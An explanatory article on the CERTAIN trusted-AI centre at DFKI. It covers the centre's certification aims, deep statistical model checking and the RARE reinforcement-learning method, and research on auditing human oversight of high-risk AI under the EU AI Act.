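# CERTAIN at DFKI: research on certifying, validating and verifying AI systems

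## What CERTAIN is and what it means by guarantees

CERTAIN, the Center for European Research in Trusted AI, is a research consortium in Saarbrücken, Germany. Its members look for ways to show in advance how an AI system will behave, and for tests that an outside body could use to certify it. Legally, CERTAIN is part of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). It is separate from EU projects of the same name, such as the Horizon Europe project "Certification for Ethical and Regulatory Transparency in Artificial Intelligence", which Kovac, Neumaier and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards a Framework for Supporting the Ethical and Regulatory Certification of AI*.

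DFKI opened the centre on 19 September 2023 with a ceremony at Saarland University. The state of Saarland and the EU's regional development fund finance it through the ToCERTAIN project. In its press release *CERTAIN* (2023), DFKI promised technology to guarantee that AI systems "perform exactly as they were designed to do". On the project's page, *ToCertain*, DFKI calls the current state of research and application "still very inadequate" in this respect and adds that industry is already asking for certification.

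CERTAIN lists four goals:

- to do research on the trustworthiness of AI;
- to work with industry, standards bodies and politicians on certification requirements, trust labels and public understanding of AI;
- to "defragment" a European field in which many groups work on neighbouring problems with unclear objectives;
- to run conferences, workshops and other channels between its partners and the public.

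Only the research produces evidence about how AI systems behave. The work with standards bodies produces requirements that people can compare that evidence with.

Philipp Slusallek, who directs DFKI's Saarbrücken site, founded CERTAIN and is its scientific director. Kevin Baum, a member of the executive board, works on ethics and human oversight of AI. Timo Gros studies how to make AI robust in safety-critical uses, and Verena Wolf, a member of the advisory board, builds mechanistic knowledge into neural networks. André Meyer-Vitali writes about engineering trustworthy systems. Sarah Sterz of Saarland University, a panellist at CERTAIN's *2nd Trusted AI Day* in February 2026, works on human oversight under European law.

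DFKI has other projects on trustworthy AI, whose results can easily be mistaken for CERTAIN's. In DFKI's *Trustworthy AI*, Slusallek distinguishes CERTAIN from the quality centre in Kaiserslautern that DFKI runs with MISSION KI, a government-funded initiative behind a voluntary quality standard. The quality centre provides testing and advice to companies, while CERTAIN connects researchers across Europe, does basic research on methods and develops ethical guidelines.

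### Verification, validation and certification

Verification means checking that a system meets a stated specification. For a driver-assistance system that brakes when someone steps into the road, engineers might specify that a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road must stop for an adult who appears 30 metres ahead, and then test or prove that it does. Validation means checking that the system does what its users need under the conditions in which they will use it. A car can meet its specification and still fail validation if the specification left out rain or people pushing bicycles. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body, such as one of Germany's TÜV inspection companies, that the system meets set requirements.

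"Guarantee" is CERTAIN's own term and is looser than "certification". It covers any claim about a system's behaviour that is backed by a proof, a test or an inspection. In its mission statement, CERTAIN promises both "guarantees and certifications", but a centre that helps to build a system is not independent of it, so another organisation would have to issue the certificate. DFKI names TÜV and the electrical engineering association VDE as the kind of organisation it works with.

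Much of CERTAIN's interest in certificates comes from the EU AI Act, which sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. These are systems used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, or in products such as medical devices. An amendment of July 2026 moved the start of the requirements for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Article 14 requires human oversight, which means that people watch the system in use and can detect faults and step in.

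The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own conformity, so a system can be lawful without independent certification. *AI Engineering for Trust by Design* (Meyer-Vitali, 2024) therefore overstates the law when it says the Act requires AI in risky applications "to have been validated and certified". It also doesn't define "validated" or "certified".

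Learned components are hard to check because, unlike most ordinary software, they lack a complete specification of what they should do. A programmer who tests a tax calculator knows what it should return for a given income. A pedestrian detector takes in millions of pixel values, and engineers train a network because nobody can write down which combinations amount to a pedestrian. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) traces much of the fragility of learned components to this missing specification. Engineers can test whether a component still works when the context changes only if they have specified the context they expect, and often they do this only implicitly, through their choice of training data. If every training image shows a dry street at noon, for example, dry streets and midday light are unwritten requirements.

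Meyer-Vitali adds that the outputs of a learned system are probabilistic and that a question may have more than one right answer. Engineers usually test such a system on data kept out of training. A good score shows that the system can handle cases resembling the test data, but not that it can tell a normal situation from an abnormal one. Engineers design a system for certain conditions, such as motorways by day, which are called its operational design domain. A detector may score 99.9% inside that domain and still give equally confident outputs outside it.

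He concludes that nobody can guarantee correctness under all circumstances, and that the aim moves "from guarantees of correctness towards verifying for plausibility". This is far more modest than the promise of 2023, and CERTAIN's leaders differ in emphasis. Slusallek said at the launch that ethical discussion of AI makes sense only if it rests on guarantees. Baum, on an earlier version of the CERTAIN website, pointed out that people also trust institutions and organisations, which formal proof cannot cover, and he thinks AI is in a similar position. He also warned that researchers do not yet understand well which desirable properties of an AI model are compatible. A guarantee of fairness might reduce accuracy, and proving either property would not settle which to prefer.

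### Four routes to a guarantee

DFKI sorts CERTAIN's technical aims into guarantees by design, by tools, by insight and by interaction. CERTAIN showed a demonstration for each at Hannover Messe 2025, an industrial trade fair. DFKI's announcement, *CERTAIN*, and the recap by CERTAIN (2025) both describe each demonstration in one line and give no error rates or test sets. These descriptions show what sort of tool the centre has in mind, but not how well any of the tools works. What follows about the claims the tools could support is inferred from them.

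"By design" means that developers build verifiable safety and fairness features into a system from the start. The demonstration was a content checker that screens data before training. Such a checker could support the claim that the training data contains no forbidden content except what the checker missed. That claim doesn't cover the model's behaviour, since a model can combine harmless pieces into something harmful.

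Guarantees by tools come from systematic testing. CERTAIN showed a method for checking whether a generative AI system's output is admissible, and the strength of the resulting claim depends on how the method is used. If a tester draws 1,000 independent outputs and finds none inadmissible, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate of inadmissible outputs is below about 0.3%, for prompts drawn in the same way and provided the checker misses nothing. Gros works on deep statistical model checking, which applies the same kind of reasoning to learned controllers in simulation. Instead of sampling, a developer could run the checker on every output in service and block any that fail. The claim would then cover only the outputs that reach the user.

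For insight, the centre showed visualisation and explainability methods. These can support a claim about a particular decision, such as that the detector reacted to the zebra crossing and not to the person on it. Finding such a fault is very useful to an engineer. But an explanation does not give a failure rate, and it is misleading if it does not reflect what the network computed.

DFKI uses the word "guarantee" most loosely for interaction, where it means that human feedback goes into the development of a system. The demonstration was an interface in which a user changes parameters and gets new predictions. This can show how much a prediction changes when an input changes. Showing that people's feedback makes a system safer would require comparing the system before and after the feedback, using a measure fixed in advance.

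In a June 2025 programme statement, CERTAIN says that guarantees should be an integral part of how a system is built, with verification and validation procedures to establish its performance, security and limits. It also says that it creates "real orientation" and not labels, although defining trust labels is among its published goals. The statement ends with the slogan "not just promised but guaranteed", but it only describes what CERTAIN intends to do, so evidence that it delivers such guarantees has to come from the papers of the people involved.

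### Trust by Design and the case for explicit knowledge

Meyer-Vitali's paper gives the fullest argument for the route by design. It is a short workshop paper that proposes an engineering discipline and reports no experiment. He rests the discipline on four pillars:

- **Models and explanations.** The system contains explicit knowledge, such as physical laws, legal rules or medical models, alongside what it has learned from data.
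- **Causality and grounding.** It represents what causes what, and ties its concepts to things in the world.
- **Modularity and compositionality.** Engineers build it from parts small enough to check one at a time, with stated conditions on what goes into each part and what comes out.
- **Human agency and oversight.** A person keeps the final decision and the responsibility, even after delegating the task.

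A follow-up paper, *Human-AI Engineering for Adults* (Meyer-Vitali and Mulder, 2024), adds maturity models as a fifth pillar. Its maturity model grades an AI agent by how autonomously it acts, how richly it communicates with its human teammates and how widely it affects society.

The argument for explicit knowledge is that a robust system must react sensibly to abnormal conditions. It must therefore notice when its assumptions stop holding, which it can do only if they are written down. Knowledge such as the laws of motion also stays true in situations the training data don't cover, so a network that must respect those laws can rule out impossible answers there. In CERTAIN's usage, a neuro-explicit model combines a neural network with explicit knowledge such as rules, physics or a causal model. CERTAIN's *Method* page on neuro-explicit modelling argues more briefly, as does Meyer-Vitali's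 paper, that a system need not learn from data what its developers have represented explicitly, and that such knowledge can steer learning towards better generalisation, robustness and interpretability.

Meyer-Vitali also makes the more sweeping claim that large language models contain no grammar or semantics of any kind. This fits poorly with work from the same project. An earlier copy of DFKI's *ToCertain* page lists *Modular Arithmetic: Language Models Solve Math Digit by Digit*, a paper by Tanja Bäumel, Simon Ostermann and colleagues that looks for orderly structure inside such models. His argument does not depend on the claim, because it requires only that nobody can predict where a purely learned model will fail.

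The benefit of adding explicit knowledge to a neural network depends on where it is added. *Introducing the Neuroexplicit Models Blog* (Lee, 2025), written for a research training group on neuroexplicit models, distinguishes three ways of building them. Developers can train an ordinary network on structured knowledge or in a simulator that obeys physics. This is comparatively easy, but the result is still purely neural, and Lee says it gives no formal guarantee of respecting a hard constraint. Developers can also join a network to a separate explicit component, which may keep any guarantees it already had, but there is no standard way to connect the two, and they can interfere with each other when trained together. Or they can design a new architecture around the property they want, though it may suit only some tasks, or several such properties may conflict.

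Lee's example of a purpose-built design is the B-cos network of Böhle, Fritz and Schiele. An ordinary linear unit with weights of length one outputs ‖x‖ cos θ, where ‖x‖ is the length of its input and θ is the angle between input and weights. A B-cos unit outputs ‖x‖ |cos θ|^B, with the sign of cos θ. At an angle of 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so B = 2 cuts the response from half of the maximum to a quarter. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with patterns in the input. For any given input, a stack of these units also reduces to a single linear transformation, which shows exactly how much each pixel contributed. According to Lee, the design loses little accuracy. It ensures a faithful explanation of how the network classified an image, even when the classification is wrong.

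The braking system shows what remains to check when a learned detector feeds an explicit rule. Suppose the rule is to brake as soon as the distance to a pedestrian falls to the stopping distance, v·t + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², this distance is about 19 metres. Anyone can inspect the rule, and a short proof shows that the car stops in time if the numbers are right. But on a wet road the deceleration might be only 4 m/s², and the car then needs about 31 metres. It hits the pedestrian even though the proof is valid, because the explicit knowledge was wrong for the conditions. The rule also doesn't help if the detector never reports the pedestrian. Splitting the system into parts makes the rule provable, but the detector, which is the hardest part to verify, is no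 easier to verify than before. The split does show engineers where to spend their testing, but that is a smaller gain than "Trust by Design" suggests.

Meyer-Vitali illustrates causal models with the equation Z = 2X + 3Y, in which X and Y are causes of Z. If X is 1 and Y is 2, then Z is 8. The equation also gives the counterfactual result that Z would have been 10 if X had been 2. A correlation between X and Z could not support that conclusion, because it doesn't show which variable causes the other. Among other benefits, Meyer-Vitali expects causal models to be robust when the data change, because they can separate relevant variables from accidental ones, and to help with fairness, because they can show whether a decision would have been the same for a person of another sex or race.

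All of this assumes that the arrows point the right way. According to CERTAIN's *Method* page on causal modelling, the models rest on expert knowledge, assumptions and inferences from data, and "ideally" experiments test them. Data held back from training is not enough to test them, because two models with opposite arrows may fit the same observations equally well and differ only in what they predict when somebody intervenes. For the car, engineers can intervene by wetting a test track and measuring what happens, but for a hiring system nobody can change an applicant's sex, along with everything in her life that followed from it, and run the application again. Meyer-Vitali's statement that causal AI "can remove bias" is therefore too strong for uses like hiring, which the AI Act counts as high-risk, because the result depends on a diagram that experts drew and that no experiment can fully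 confirm. His and Mulder's worked example is also a proposal of this kind. It is a causal graph that links weather, values and duties to heating, travel and carbon emissions in a city, and they reason from it without fitting it to measurements from any city.

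## Experiments and proofs on how learned systems behave

Timo Gros and his colleagues study neural networks that make long series of decisions, such as steering a car around a track. Their training method RARE, published under CERTAIN's name, builds on deep statistical model checking (DSMC), which Gros and others developed at Saarland University before CERTAIN opened.

### Measuring a policy by simulation

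*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) evaluates neural networks that serve as an agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action. Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) starts from a Markov decision process, a model that lists the states a system can be in, the actions open to the agent in each state, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. The model has a definite success rate only once the agent's policy is fixed. DSMC uses the trained network to make every choice, so the only remaining uncertainty is the random outcome of each action. A computer can then run the model many times and count how often a simulated car crashes or reaches its goal. The checker queries the network at each step but does not need to examine its internal workings.

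The share of successful runs is an estimate of the true success rate. The user sets a tolerance ε and a risk κ, and the checker must run enough simulations to keep the probability of an error larger than ε below κ.

The test case was Racetrack, a game in which a car must cross a grid from a starting line to a goal line without touching a wall. At each step the network can change the car's speed by one unit in each direction. The change fails with some probability, as it might on a slippery road. There is no traffic, the weather never changes, and the network always receives the car's exact position and speed.

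Even in this simple world, the best networks crashed with a probability above 0.5 from significant parts of the two larger maps when actions had a 20% chance of failing. On the smallest map, the probability was mostly below 0.1. The usual training statistics also failed to reveal serious faults. On one map, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, while the chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25.

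Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues found a similar problem in their paper on *PyDSMC*, a software tool from DFKI. When they tested agents separately after every training step, the reward curve recorded during training mostly lay outside the 95% confidence interval from the test runs. The curve also peaked at a different time than the test results, so a developer who kept the agent from its peak would get one well below the best available. This is partly because agents take random exploratory actions during training, and because the policy changes while the developer is averaging its results.

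PyDSMC is also much easier for an outside tester to apply than the original DSMC. The original needs a formal, executable model of the task, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes, while PyDSMC needs only a simulator with the Gymnasium interface, which most developers in the field already use. But without a formal model, the tester can't compute how well the best possible policy would have done.

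### How many runs are enough

Each run either succeeds or fails. For n independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured success rate differs from the true one by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no larger than κ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/κ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3.689, and dividing by 0.0002 gives 18,445 runs. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, but reducing κ adds few runs because the number grows only logarithmically as κ shrinks.

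In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call this formula the Okamoto bound. They consider it sound but inefficient. Sound means that its intervals contain the true value at least as often as claimed, whatever that value is. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method for yes-or-no outcomes such as coin tosses, is also sound and needs fewer than 10,000 runs for the same ε and κ.

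Gros and his co-authors used ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05 for DSMC, but they probably did not make 18,445 runs each time. Their software offers the Okamoto bound as one of several methods. In the 2022 experiments, the number of runs varied across the map and was higher where the policy's results were more erratic. The RARE paper gives the error bound but does not name the method behind it. For a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) adapted the RARE team's DSMC code and set its minimum to ten runs per state during training. Having a minimum also suggests a rule that stops the runs once the results look settled.

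Such rules can fall far short of their stated confidence. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time, and a checker stops once it has done at least ten runs and the textbook confidence interval extends at most 0.01 to either side. The first ten runs all succeed with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The measured variance is then zero, the interval shrinks to a point, and the checker reports a success rate of 100%. This error is five times the tolerance, and it occurs in about 60% of cases instead of 5%. Nothing indicates that the published RARE results suffer from this, but an auditor would have to know the stopping rule before accepting the 95%. PyDSMC offers sound methods for probabilities and other quantities with known limits, alongside the standard methods, which the PyDSMC paper describes as flawed but widely used.

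The confidence level also applies to one estimate at a time. Gros and his co-authors present many results as heat maps, with a separate estimate for each cell of the track. On a map of 1,000 cells, a 5% risk per cell allows for about 50 estimates that are off by more than ε. To be 95% sure that every estimate on the map is within ε, a tester could divide κ by 1,000. By Hoeffding's formula, this raises the number of runs per cell to about 53,000, less than three times as many, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the extra runs.

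### How RARE chooses what to practise

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards by trial and error. On Racetrack, the reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −20 for hitting a wall and zero otherwise. A car that always starts at the starting line of a difficult map may almost never reach the goal, which leaves the network little to learn from.

Gros and others had earlier added evaluation stages to training, in which DSMC tests the policy. Training then concentrates on the places where the policy did badly. The method needed a wide range of starting positions, which many tasks do not have. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by letting the program collect its own starting positions. Gros and Müller list CERTAIN as one of their affiliations, and the ToCERTAIN project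 paid for part of the work.

RARE repeats four steps:

1. While the network trains, the program stores states that look useful for learning. A state qualifies if the network's forecast of future reward jumps unexpectedly from that state to the next, or if the network has rarely seen anything like it.
2. Every 10,000 episodes, training pauses. The program thins out the archive, to between 127 and 292 states on the Racetrack maps, and uses DSMC to estimate how well the policy does from each of them and from the original starting states.
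3. For each state it estimates the regret, which is the gap between the best possible performance and the current one. Nobody knows the best possible performance, so the program uses the best value it has measured nearby in earlier pauses. If it has never measured one there, it assumes a perfect score.
4. Training resumes with more attention to states of high regret. A further weight keeps the original starting states in play, so that the network does not forget the actual task.

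The fourth step has two versions. RARE-ID restarts the car more often in high-regret states. RARE-PR chooses restart states without using regret, but when it updates the network, it replays more of the experience from episodes that began in high-regret states.

Regret matters because some places are inherently dangerous. Suppose the car succeeds 28% of the time from a narrow alley where the best earlier result was 30%, and 50% of the time from a wide bend where the best was 90%. A method based only on failures would spend more time on the alley, where there is little left to gain. The estimated regret is 0.02 for the alley and 0.40 for the bend, so RARE trains on the bend. To test this, Gros and colleagues built a map with such an alley and ran the method with and without regret. RARE-ID did significantly better with regret, in average reward and in the chance of reaching the goal.

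But the estimate misses states where the policy has always done badly, because the best value on record there is also bad. A state that scores 0.1 in two successive pauses gets a regret of zero, even if a good driver would succeed there nine times out of ten. RARE gives every state a minimum priority, so the car still visits them, but the method no longer singles out the ones with consistently bad results. This is a weakness in a safety method, because an inspector would most want to know about those states.

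### What RARE achieved

The experiments compared RARE with three other methods. Deep Q-learning (DQN) is a standard algorithm that trains a network to predict the future reward of each action. Its variant DQNPR replays experiences more often when the network predicted them badly. Like RARE, Go-Explore restarts from stored states, but it selects mainly the states it has visited least and does not take safety into account. The tests included three Racetrack maps and a MiniGrid task in which an agent must open a door and avoid randomly moving obstacles.

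| Task | States (approximate or upper limit) | Chance that an acceleration fails | Result for both RARE versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| River (Racetrack) | 99,764 | 50% | No clear advantage |
| Maze (Racetrack) | 155,136 | 25% | Better than all three other methods |
| Hansen-bigger (Racetrack) | 299,008 | 25% | Better than all three other methods |
| DynObsDoor (MiniGrid) | 30 billion | Does not apply | Better than Go-Explore; DQN and DQNPR never found the goal |

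The paper shows most results as bar charts and gives exact figures only for one illustrative Racetrack map. On that map, the car reached the goal with probability 0.50 after training with DQN, 0.65 with Go-Explore and 0.74 with RARE.

The size of RARE's advantage is hard to judge for two reasons. Several agents were trained per method, but the averages include only those that reached the goal at all. A method that failed in four trainings out of five could therefore look as good as one that always worked, and the difference would matter a lot to a developer who can train only once. RARE also uses far more simulation. During training its tolerance is 0.05, for which Hoeffding's formula requires 738 runs per state. With 292 archived states, one pause could take about 215,000 simulated drives, more than twice the 100,000 episodes of the whole training. An adaptive stopping rule would need fewer,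 but DQN gets none of these extra drives. The results show that RARE learns more from the same number of training episodes, but not whether it learns more from the same amount of computing.

### What a success rate of 0.74 is worth

The car fails to reach its goal in 26% of attempts, so it is not safe, and the paper does not claim otherwise. It is unclear how many of these failures are due to the network. Accelerations fail at random, so perhaps no driver could reach the goal every time, and the paper does not give the best possible success rate for comparison.

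Even if DSMC reported a success rate of 1.00 with ε = 0.01, the policy might still fail once in 100 drives. If a certification body demanded fewer than one failure in 10,000 drives, Hoeffding's formula with ε = 0.0001 would require about 184 million runs. A tester who expects no failures can use far fewer, since about 30,000 runs without a failure support the same claim with 95% confidence. One failure would mean more runs or a rejection. Doing 30,000 runs takes much less effort in a simulator than on a real road.

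The more serious limit is the simulator itself. The error bound covers only sampling error in the simulated runs, not differences between the simulator and a real road. In the 2022 study, Gros and colleagues took a network trained with a 20% chance of failed actions and tested it at 50%. Its chance of reaching the goal matched that of the best possible policy only near the goal line and fell well short elsewhere. An estimate made at 20% could have been accurate to the second decimal place without showing how the network would perform on a more slippery road, and real roads differ from Racetrack in much more than grip.

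An auditor could still use DSMC to support a narrower claim, for example that a given version of a network reaches the goal at a stated rate in a stated simulator. The auditor would need to specify the network version, the number of runs and the statistical method beforehand, and vary conditions such as the grip. Failures are useful even without a certificate, because a heat map shows engineers where the network needs more training.

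### RARE in continuous control

Racetrack and MiniGrid are divided into cells and allow only a few actions, while a real vehicle can turn its steering wheel by any amount. Scherer added RARE to two common learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and tested it in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with continuous movement. Two robots, a simple "point" and a harder "car", had to circle an area or drive to a series of goals. Any safety violation ended the episode, and the survival rate was the share of episodes without one.

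The circle task provides better evidence because Scherer trained each method five times. With the car and the original rewards, both RARE versions raised the average survival rate over plain SAC on the two levels with hazards. With PPO on the first of these levels, RARE's average was slightly worse, but the standard deviation between trainings fell from 0.22 to 0.06, which helps developers who need predictable results. But with the point robot on the hardest level, plain SAC survived essentially every episode, and both RARE versions did considerably worse. When Scherer added a penalty for violations to the reward, RARE's advantage mostly shrank or disappeared.

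Each method was trained only once on the goal task, so chance could explain any single difference. With rewards only for reaching goals, the car on the hardest level earned an average of 5.58 with RARE and 1.30 with plain PPO, but its survival rate was 0.36 with RARE and 0.85 without. A goal was worth 5 points, so the RARE car reached about one goal per episode and usually crashed. Scherer thinks the PPO car survived mainly because it hardly did anything. Survival rate alone would have favoured the PPO car, so a safety test also needs to measure whether the system does its job.

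Scherer concludes that RARE can improve safety in some, but not all, continuous tasks. That seems fair for the circle task, but the goal task adds very little support. The experiments also did not quite use RARE as a safety method, because the evaluation stages measured average reward instead of survival. Scherer also had to modify the simulator to return a robot to an earlier state, which is impossible with a physical car halfway through a skid. The RARE paper suggests using a second policy to drive back to the stored state, but for dangerous states that would mean deliberately recreating the danger. RARE is therefore mainly a method for training in simulation, and the resulting policy would still need tests on the real machine.

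### Sampling and proof

Sampling can show that a failure is unlikely but cannot rule it out. Probabilistic model checking goes further by calculating probabilities from all the states and transitions in a model. Gros and colleagues used it to find the best possible success rate in their test on the slippery track. Even the best policy could not reach the goal with certainty, but the network did worse than that policy over much of the map. The calculation therefore separated the network's mistakes from the risk that no policy could avoid, which simulating the network alone could not have done.

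Exhaustive checking requires the whole state space to be available, and the largest version of the track had almost 150 million states. DSMC needed hardly more runs per starting cell there than on the small version, although each run took longer. Exhaustive checking becomes more attractive for very rare failures, because it covers rare and common events alike, while the number of samples DSMC needs can grow enormously.

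Exhaustive methods can also go wrong. Value iteration is a standard algorithm in this kind of model checking. Budde and colleagues recall that a common rule for stopping it could give arbitrarily wrong answers until researchers found the problem and corrected it in many settings. Even a correct calculation, like the proof about the braking car, holds only under its model's assumptions.

Other researchers prove properties of a neural network directly, for example with automated logical reasoning. According to Gros and colleagues, such work mostly concerns a single decision, meaning one input and its output. A car can make many decisions that each look acceptable and still enter a bend too fast. DSMC's main strength is that it tests the whole sequence of decisions, though it provides statistical confidence instead of proof.

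In the 2022 experiments, DSMC also gave the network the exact state of the simulated world. A network that drives by camera would first have to work out from the image where the car and the obstacles are. Gros and his co-authors leave this case to future work because the model would have to represent everything relevant in the picture. In a car that brakes for pedestrians, DSMC as it stands could test the part that decides when to brake, but not the part that detects pedestrians.

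## Conceptual work on auditing human oversight

The AI Act also sets requirements for the people who oversee high-risk systems, such as recruiters, and they can't be tested in a simulator the way a driving policy can. Kevin Baum has written a series of papers on how an auditor could check these people's work, several of them with Sarah Sterz or the psychologist Markus Langer. The ToCERTAIN project partly funded several of the papers. They consist almost entirely of definitions and arguments, and none of those discussed here measures how many faults an overseer catches.

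### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. "As appropriate and proportionate", the provider must enable overseers to:

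- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people biometrically, Article 14 also forbids the deployer from acting on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

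An auditor can test a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to check whether someone is aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss how difficult the Act's duty concerning this awareness is to enforce, and propose that the European standards now in preparation refer to current research on the bias. A provider can easily put a warning in the manual, but a recruiter who has read it may still accept a bad ranking when tired or rushed.

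### Four conditions for effective oversight

The Act does not define "effective". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer needs four things to be effective, and that having all four is also enough: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

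Causal power means being able to change the system or its effects. A recruiter lacks it if the hiring software shows an "override" button but has already sent the rejections. Sterz and her co-authors call such a button a pseudo-option.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and choose a remedy. A recruiter who sees only a score of 62 cannot tell that the tool marked an applicant down for two years of parental leave. An explanation of the score might be enough, since epistemic access does not require perfect knowledge.

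Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out. A recruiter who is exhausted after 300 applications may no longer be able to concentrate, however good the software is. The paper's own example is a fleet of self-driving vehicles so dull to watch that any normal person's mind would wander.

Fitting intentions suit the role of overseer, which means wanting to reduce risks while giving other interests their due. Sterz and her co-authors describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates but, as overseer, must also prevent unfairness. The two duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable.

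According to the paper, a person is morally responsible when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A recruiter who never had a working way to override rejections is therefore not to blame for them, even if the company named the recruiter as the overseer.

The paper also lists sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight. Automation bias damages every condition except causal power. It is partly rational, because someone watching a reliable system has good reason to turn their attention elsewhere, but after a long time without mishaps it can become "learned carelessness". One possible remedy is to show overseers the output only after they have formed their own opinion. Accountability makes people more careful, but if every override requires a written report, they may let a bad output stand.

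Most items on Article 14's list fit the conditions, but Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven. It includes a stop button but leaves "understanding" vague, mentions only one of many psychological biases, and omits the system's input. Almost nothing in it corresponds to intentions, because the law deals with what people do.

The conditions have a similar weakness, because their definitions depend on words like "sufficient" and "fitting". The paper defends this wording on the grounds that a factory robot and an admissions tool need different kinds of oversight, but it doesn't say how much is enough. The conditions are therefore a good guide to what an auditor should examine, but they don't set a threshold for passing. To find out whether a recruiter's knowledge is sufficient, the auditor would have to see whether the recruiter notices faults. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025),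 defines effectiveness by the result and requires "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes".

Critics such as Ben Green doubt that people can provide effective oversight. They point to studies in which people missed a machine's errors or overrode correct outputs, and Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them. Sterz and colleagues reply that the findings are mixed, that operators have caught errors in some studies, and that nobody can settle the dispute without first defining effective oversight. That is a good reason to define the term, but a definition does not provide the evidence Green wants.

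### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) ask how an auditor could obtain evidence of such compliance. They describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments. Veronika Lazar works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

Their sample checklist has three items, all taken almost directly from Article 14: the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, has had adequate training on what the system can and cannot do, and has a stop button. Auditors are used to this format and it costs little. But a checklist can record that training took place without showing that it worked. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, since one could add items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

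*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) offers a much fuller list, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The list turns Articles 9 to 15 into guiding questions for companies that build recruitment tools on another firm's language model. The questions help companies collect evidence, but Punzi and her co-authors leave empirical evaluation to future work.

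In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded which faulty outputs they noticed and whether they overrode the right ones. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining a score. Such experiments measure what the Act is meant to achieve, but they require money and people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not transfer from one use to another, because watching a vehicle requires long vigilance while judging applications requires ethical reasoning. It is also unclear whether a company would have to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff.

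*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as signal detection, which means picking out a signal from noise. The following example is invented. A hiring tool makes 1,000 decisions to invite or reject applicants, and 50 are faulty. The overseer flags 80% of the faulty decisions and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
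|---|---|---|
| Faulty decisions (50) | 40 caught | 10 missed |
| Sound decisions (950) | 95 false alarms | 855 left alone |

The overseer has taken the course, has read the warning about automation bias and has a stop button, so an auditor with the sample checklist would pass the set-up. But if the overseer reverses every flagged decision, this corrects 40 wrong decisions and creates 95 new ones, leaving the company with 105, compared with 50 if nobody had intervened. If a colleague reviews the 135 flagged cases instead and judges them all correctly, only the 10 wrong decisions that were not flagged remain. An auditor could not tell these two procedures apart using the sample checklist.

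A tester also needs both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, because an overseer can catch more faults simply by flagging more decisions. In the standard model of signal detection, an overseer with the same ability to tell faulty decisions from sound ones could catch 45 of 50 faults (90%) by accepting false alarms on 190 of 950 sound decisions (20%).

The example also shows why experiments take so long. If a tester sees an overseer catch 40 of 50 faulty decisions, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 66% to 90%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points requires 738 faulty decisions under Hoeffding's formula. If 5% of decisions are faulty, the overseer would have to review about 14,800 decisions, which would take around 246 hours at one minute each. The tester could save time by planting extra faults, but people relax when a system is reliable,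 so an overseer who sees a fault in every second case would probably be more alert than at work.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an experiment when the checklist gives no clear result. This would not help in the invented example, where the checklist gives a clear but wrong result. It would be safer to require at least a small experiment wherever a missed fault could do serious harm.

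The example also assumes that somebody knows which 50 decisions are faulty. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that there may be no such ground truth for fairness, because it has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. In another invented case, 60 of 100 applicants from the city and 30 of 100 from the countryside hold a required certificate, and the tool invites exactly those who hold it. The tool is fair by one common definition, because everyone with the certificate has the same chance, but unfair by another that requires equal invitation rates. Until someone chooses a definition, nobody can say how many unfair decisions the overseer missed. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify after the fact whatever it had done.

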